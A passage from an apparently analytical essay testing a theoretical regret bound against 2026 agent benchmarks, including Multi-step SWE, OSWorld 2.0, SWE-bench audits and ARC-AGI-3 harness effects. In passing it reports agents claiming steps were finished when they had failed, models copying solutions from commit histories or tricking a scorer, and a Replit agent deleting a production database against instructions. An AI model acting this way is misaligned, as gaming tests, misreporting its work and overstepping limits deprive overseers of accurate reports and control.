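Like METR's tasks, most software benchmarks check only the final result, so their depth is 1. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) comes closer to the sequential goals in Theorem 1. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, such as building an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrading it one version at a time to 5.5. The agent starts each step from the code it left after the last one. A program grades every step, and the agent solves the task only if it passes them all, so the depth of the goal is the number of steps.

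Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on each task in November 2026. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Tasks solved, average of four runs | Tasks solved at least once | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |

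If Opus 5.5 had a δ of 0.815 on every goal with 8.3 steps, the average length here, Theorem 1 would give no information about a transition with P = 0.5. The actual results are worse than this, because on 38 of the 69 tasks no model succeeded in any of the 36 runs. Every step has a reference solution, so these tasks are probably solvable.

The models also differ in how evenly their successes are spread across tasks. Gemini 4 Argon solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once, not far below the 35% expected if its average success rate applied to every task. For Claude Fable 5.1, the corresponding figures are 24.6% and 54%. Fable's successes were concentrated on a few tasks, which it solved nearly three times out of four.

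Success was uneven within tasks too. If Opus 5.5 had passed each step independently 56.8% of the time, it would have completed about 1% of eight-step chains. It completed 18.5% of its chains. Over all models, steps succeeded 70.2% of the time after a passed step and 14.1% of the time after a failed one. Errors carried forward in the code could explain this difference, but so could some tasks being harder throughout. Zeng and colleagues did not start each step from a correct solution of the earlier ones, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

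The failures often look like mistaken beliefs rather than slips. A Qwen 3.8 Max agent building a mail server reversed two arguments in a command to match a test it had written itself, although the correct standard was in its workspace. A Fable 5.1 agent passed all the public tests for a page-layout engine, only two of which covered floating elements, but failed the hidden tests, which included 22 on floating elements. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported finishing the step and mentioned no problem. Steps with such reports still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps.

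### Strong and weak areas of the same model

A model's average on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its δ on another. In *Multi-step SWE*, Fable 5.1 solved 45.8% of the tasks on speeding up existing libraries but 1.3% of those on upgrading a system from version to version. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly every problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, but completed only 6.9% of Zeng and colleagues' chains.

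Astra's mathematics scores show great ability, but they aren't evidence that it meets the premise of Theorem 1, because a mathematics problem has no environment to steer. The agent writes an answer and a grader checks it, so its actions have no uncertain effects to predict. The software chains do have such effects, because every change can break behaviour that an earlier step established.

Even within computer use, scores can fall sharply when tasks become longer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the verified version of OSWorld, a benchmark whose tasks take a person about two minutes. It completed only about a fifth of the longer tasks in OSWorld's successor.

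### OSWorld 2.0 and partial credit

The successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), contains 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the rules in a PDF, finding the amounts in receipts and bank records, and getting an employee's details from an earlier report. It also has to adjust the claim when a new email arrives partway through. A program then checks the final state of the computer against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task.

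The benchmark measures full completion, which counts a task only if the agent satisfies every checkpoint, and partial credit, which averages the points earned over all 108 tasks. In June 2026 Opus 4.8 was the best of the models tested, with 20.6% full completion and 54.8% partial credit. It therefore earned about 43% of the points, on average, on the tasks it did not complete. GPT-6 Astra later scored 72.6% on partial credit.

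Astra's partial-credit score of 72.6% is compatible with any completion rate from 0 to 72.6%. An agent that satisfies 72.6% of the checkpoints on every task gets this score without completing any task, so its δ is 1 on every task. An agent that completes 72.6% of the tasks and scores zero on the rest gets the same score. If an agent satisfied each checkpoint independently with a probability of 72.6%, it would complete a task with 27 checkpoints about once in 6,000 tries.

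Each checkpoint has its own chance of success and is a simpler goal than the whole task. Repeated runs with results for each checkpoint would show which checkpoints an agent reliably achieves. The whole task would still have a depth of 1, because the program checks all the checkpoints at the end and in no particular order. Together they describe one set of acceptable final states.

Partial scores can also vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs. The paper's explanation is that early choices in a long task determine which later steps are still possible.

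Changing the harness also changes the agent, in the theorem's terms. The main results in *OSWorld 2.0* come from agents that mostly work through the screen, by clicking and typing. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that also runs commands and scripts inside the same virtual machine.

### When the test is wrong

Inferring δ directly from a score requires assuming that the best possible agent would solve every task. Two audits by OpenAI make that assumption doubtful for widely used software benchmarks.

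SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the code and a description of the problem, and its fix counts only if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

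The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. If the 82 faulty problems were unsolvable, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%. An agent that scored 80.9% by solving only problems from the other 418 would then have an average δ of about 0.03, compared with 0.19 if every problem is solvable. The worst-case δ can be even further off, because a single impossible task that the agent always fails makes it appear to be 1, although that failure, like those on the unsolvable river crossings, does not count toward δ.

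GPT-5.2 still solved 31 of the faulty tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, its reasoning included details from the project's release notes, which mention a parameter that the tests require and the description leaves out. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts. The best achievable success therefore depends on what information the best agent is allowed to have. An agent that sees the full state, including the hidden tests, could always pass, while one that sees only the description and the code might almost never pass. As in the button game, δ differs depending on which of these agents is used for comparison.

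OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review confirmed by a researcher flagged 200 tasks, and a panel of engineers flagged 249. Some tests require details that the task description omits, some descriptions point towards the wrong behaviour, and some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

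Tests that accept incomplete work make δ look too low, so a tester may claim a guarantee that does not hold. This is a more serious problem for the theorems than rejecting correct work, which can only hide a guarantee that exists. Models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks.

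According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Like the model that tricked METR's scorer, these models could succeed without working out what their code changes would do.

Customer-service tests have had similar faults. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Agents were more accurate on these 26 than on all 50. An agent's δ on the full set would have partly measured mistakes in the answer key.

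### Assumptions that fail in these environments

Even with perfect tests, this kind of work would differ from the environments in Theorem 1, partly because the agent can't see everything relevant to the task. In τ-bench, only the simulated customer knows what the customer wants. XLANG Lab's team judged that 40% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* require the agent to work out something that nobody states, and that all the agents they studied closely were weak at this. Cifuentes's theorem permits partial observation if the goals concern the true state of the environment and have no deadline. A database check meets the first condition, but the tests all limit time or steps. The limit is 500 steps in the main *OSWorld 2.0* runs and five minutes per τ-bench task in Rabanser and colleagues' study. The limit matters less in *Multi-step SWE*, where most failing agents stopped long before reaching it.

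The theorems also assume that the transition probabilities never change. New messages arrive during 10 of the 108 *OSWorld 2.0* tasks. If the message schedule is the same in every run, it can be treated as part of the hidden state, and the environment still counts as fixed. GAIA violates the assumption more clearly because its agents use the live web, which can change between runs. XLANG Lab avoided this problem by hosting its own copies of 31 web services.

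Most of these benchmarks, like METR's suite, put each task in its own environment. τ-bench comes closest to one environment with many goals, because its airline tasks share the same tools and rules, and its simulated company responds to the tools in a fixed way. A fault-free set of 26 goals is far too small to reveal the environment's transition probabilities, but a tester could add diagnostic bets about the same tools.

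Theorem 1 also assumes a deterministic agent, and setting a language model's temperature to zero does not reliably produce one. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B ten times at temperature zero with one harness, it still scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. They attribute such variation to rounding and to the way servers process many requests together. Cifuentes's theorem for random choices is therefore the appropriate one for such agents.

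Many actions in office and customer-service work cannot be undone. *OSWorld 2.0* describes one agent that published a software project with a secret access key still in it, and another that filled the last free disk space with audio files. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case outside the laboratory in which an agent from Replit deleted a production database against instructions. Testers restore the original state before each run, but the agent cannot reset it during a run. A diagnostic goal with 50 attempts at "issue a refund" would require the agent to return to the same customer, with the same booking and the same balance, before every attempt.

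## ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games

Software and office benchmarks give the agent instructions, and most agents have seen similar programs in training. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to remove both advantages. It puts the agent into a small, unfamiliar video game without explaining the rules or the goal, and counts the moves the agent needs to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, made the benchmark.

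### How the games work

ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the agent sees the grid and takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns apart from short animations. The instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise cover only the format of the reply.

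The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide, things fall, and some objects pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. People who finish a game take a median of about eight minutes, so the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity rather than length.

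When ARC Prize says that humans solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it on first contact. ARC Prize excluded candidate games that did not meet this standard. The best achievable success rate is therefore 1 in every game, which is the value δ requires, but few individuals could finish them all. Of the benchmark's 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used for the official scores of commercial models, and 55 are reserved for a competition.

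### How ARC Prize counts actions

The score compares the agent's number of actions on each level, a, with a human baseline, h. The baseline is the "upper-median" player among those who completed the level, for example the third best of five. The level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level. The test stops an agent at five times the human median number of actions, where the score is about 4%, and unfinished levels score zero. Thinking for longer doesn't lower the score. Within a game, each level's weight is its number. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so using few actions on easy levels can't make up for failing hard ones. The total score is the average over games.

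This score depends on efficiency as well as completion, so it isn't a success rate. An agent that finished every level with 1.26 times as many actions as the humans would score 63%, and so would one that matched the humans in 63% of the games and completed no levels in the rest. The first agent has a δ of 0 on the goal of winning each game, and the second has a δ of 1 on more than a third of those goals.

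### The theorem's assumptions in these games

The games fit Theorem 1's environment unusually well in two respects. They have finitely many actions, though a click can land on any of 4,096 cells, and for practical purposes finitely many states. Their rules are also fixed and deterministic, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. A new level may introduce new mechanics, but the rules stay fixed if the state includes the level number.

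The games only partly meet the assumption that the agent observes the full state. When ARC Prize's software maps a level, it identifies each state by the visible grid together with hidden variables, so two identical grids can be different states. An agent that knew the rules and remembered all its moves could usually work out the hidden variables, because the games have no randomness.

The game as a whole isn't communicating. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a reset restarts the current level but can't bring back a completed one. Within a level, the condition nearly holds, because the agent can reset from any position, even after losing, and reach whatever it could reach before. The exception is the winning move, which the agent can make only once because it ends the level, but in a game without chance one attempt is enough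 to determine a transition.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent is given its goal. Each ARC-AGI-3 game has a definite set of winning states, but by design the player has to discover which ones they are. An agent could know exactly what each key does and still lose because it never worked out what counts as winning. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks a world model.

A diagnostic goal also requires the agent to commit to a prediction with its first move, and an agent that has just entered an unknown game can only guess. In a deterministic game, a wrong guess means a δ of 1, so no agent can count on meeting the premise at the start of an unfamiliar game. An agent might meet it after some play, if its record of the game is part of the input to its policy.

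### Scores from March to November 2026

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was then the second-best of the ten players. The April version of the paper uses the upper-median baseline and puts Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. A level finished within the action limit earns at least about 4%, so Opus 4.6 can have completed at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted as in the score.

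| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, rescored | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | not stated | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | not stated | 97.72% |
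| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | not stated | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | not stated | 100.00% |

The last four rows come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one figure per model without naming the harness. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter run, so the later scores may come from adapters too. Several smaller or cheaper models on the list score poorly, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

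Astra's score of 99.9% shows that it completed every level, unless some semi-private games are far longer than the public ones, which have 183 levels in total. Missing the last level of a seven-level game would lower that game's score by a quarter and the average over 55 games by about 0.45 points. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, and a single win is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% in that game. However, 55 wins out of 55 put the average failure rate in games of this kind below about 5%.

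ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the two earlier models' recorded reasoning with a written solution for each game. According to a summary on besthub.dev, both models noticed what individual actions did, for example that a key rotated an object, but failed to turn this into a general rule that could guide a plan. Claude Opus 5 was the first model that ARC Prize saw translate a game into algebra, including equations for reflections. It finished five public games that no model had finished before.

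ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording positions, rules and planned moves. One entry gives the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as closer to binary, with models playing about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics. It had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to win. An agent that fits the binary pattern has a δ near 0 in the games it understands and near 1 in the others.

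### One model in two harnesses

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and it summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
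| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, with the adapter and the reasoning setting at "none", beat its own best Standard score by 34 points. ARC Prize counted 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, out of 480 if it ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six levels. The adapter runs solved most of the semi-private combinations, so the Standard runs probably solved little more than a third of all combinations.

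OpenAI had reported the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game from scratch each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this score with Opus 5's official 30.2%, which was measured on a different set of games, the semi-private ones.

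The harness determines how much of the history reaches the network, so one network in two harnesses makes two agents in Theorem 1's sense, each with its own δ. The choice of harness matters more in an unfamiliar game than in ordinary office work. Training can give the weights general expectations about how such games behave, but whatever is specific to this game has to be in the history, the notes or the saved reasoning. A harness that discards the reasoning also loses part of the agent's model of the game. Nayebi's result on merged histories leads to the same conclusion.

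A regret bound therefore applies to GPT-6 Astra in a particular set-up, not to the model alone. If Astra met a bound with the adapter at high effort, the guarantee would not carry over to a product that clears the context between requests, and a world model extracted from the first set-up might be badly wrong about the choices made in the second.

A harness helps more in some games than in others. In one variant of a public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but in another game it scored 0% both times. The form of the observations also matters. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five public games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 29 steps per level on these versions, and people needed 47, but the same model scored 0.40% on the official games. The translation was inexact because some of the puzzles are spatial, but the result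 suggests that much of Gemini's failure came from difficulty reading grids rather than learning rules.

### What OpenAI, ARC Prize and critics concluded

When Astra launched, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that people might one day look back on it as the model with which artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's president Greg Kamradt says that the model effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It says that the benchmark required models to build causal world models efficiently and that Astra "clears this bar", but also that the games have a narrow format and closed-ended rules, unlike the real world.

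Critics objected mainly to the harness. Live Science reports the complaint that the 99.9% result depended on software unavailable to rival developers, and TNW reports that much coverage compared it with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Chollet had already said in July that he accepts general settings that a provider offers to every user, but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of result separately. This distinction matters for judging intelligence but not for the theorem, which covers any policy, regardless of where its competence came from.

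Another objection is that models may have practised on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with the model having trained on the genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

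### What winning a new game shows

The best argument that these agents qualify starts with the fact that the semi-private games are new to them, so they can't replay a solution. Luck can't explain victory in 55 games either, because ARC Prize rejects levels that random play solves more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from some introductory ones. An agent that wins all 55 with half the moves people need must have worked out how its actions change the game. Because later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones, it must have learned most of the rules, not just a lucky route.

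Success in ARC-AGI-3's games is much stronger evidence of a world model than a solved Tower of Hanoi, where the prompt states the rules. The evidence is strong mostly because the benchmark counts actions, which δ ignores. In a level with resets, an agent that presses keys at random will win eventually, so its δ on the goal "win at some point" is 0 although it has learned nothing. Random play has a 1 in 355 chance of solving the first level of the public game ls20. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the two best entries in the benchmark's 2025 preview, which allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, relied on informed search for winning moves.

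Under a limit of 50 actions, winning is a composite goal of depth 50 in the theorem's terms, because it means winning at step 1, or at step 2, and so on up to step 50, with anything allowed on the way. Some levels take people about that many moves. But winning is still one goal, while the theorem's premise covers every goal up to that depth.

A program released by ARC Prize illustrates the objection. It scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves. Its δ is 0 on the goal of winning each game, but it couldn't pursue any other goal. Astra's wins on unseen games rule out this explanation, but they are little evidence about goals it never had to pursue, since a player can win without touching the red blocks or knowing what they do.

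An observer also learns little about what an agent knows from a winning run. Suppose a level has 1,000 positions and six actions, and the agent wins in 24 moves. Its choices convey at most 62 bits, since 6²⁴ sequences are possible. Writing down the level's full table of transitions could take up to about 60,000 bits. The agent may know far more than its run reveals, because a few rules can generate the entire table.

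Astra's behaviour in a third set-up suggests that it does. In a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, it wrote search programs, planners and its own simulators of the game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the guards' patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened. A program that returns the next position for any position and action is a world model in the theorem's sense, and one can read it directly, without any bets. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that likewise learns a game's rules as a program. With a correct simulator, a planner could pursue any target in the level, including ones the game never sets. This is the best reason to expect low regret on untested goals, but ARC Prize's scores measure only the goals the games set.

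ARC Prize counts the closed, deterministic rules as a limitation of the benchmark, but they would make a direct test easy to run. The public games are open source, so a tester can look up every true transition. The tester could stop an agent partway through a level, copy its context, and offer each copy one bet of depth 3 on a randomly chosen transition. Half the bets should name the real outcome and half a plausible wrong one. The agent can easily return to the position in question by restarting the level and repeating its earlier moves, so a failure would nearly always mean a wrong bet. If the agent got 300 such bets right, it would probably be wrong about no more than 1% of the transitions sampled. Models trained since March 2026 may have seen the public games' code, so the tester would do better with a newly written game. The tester would also need to run the test separately in each harness.
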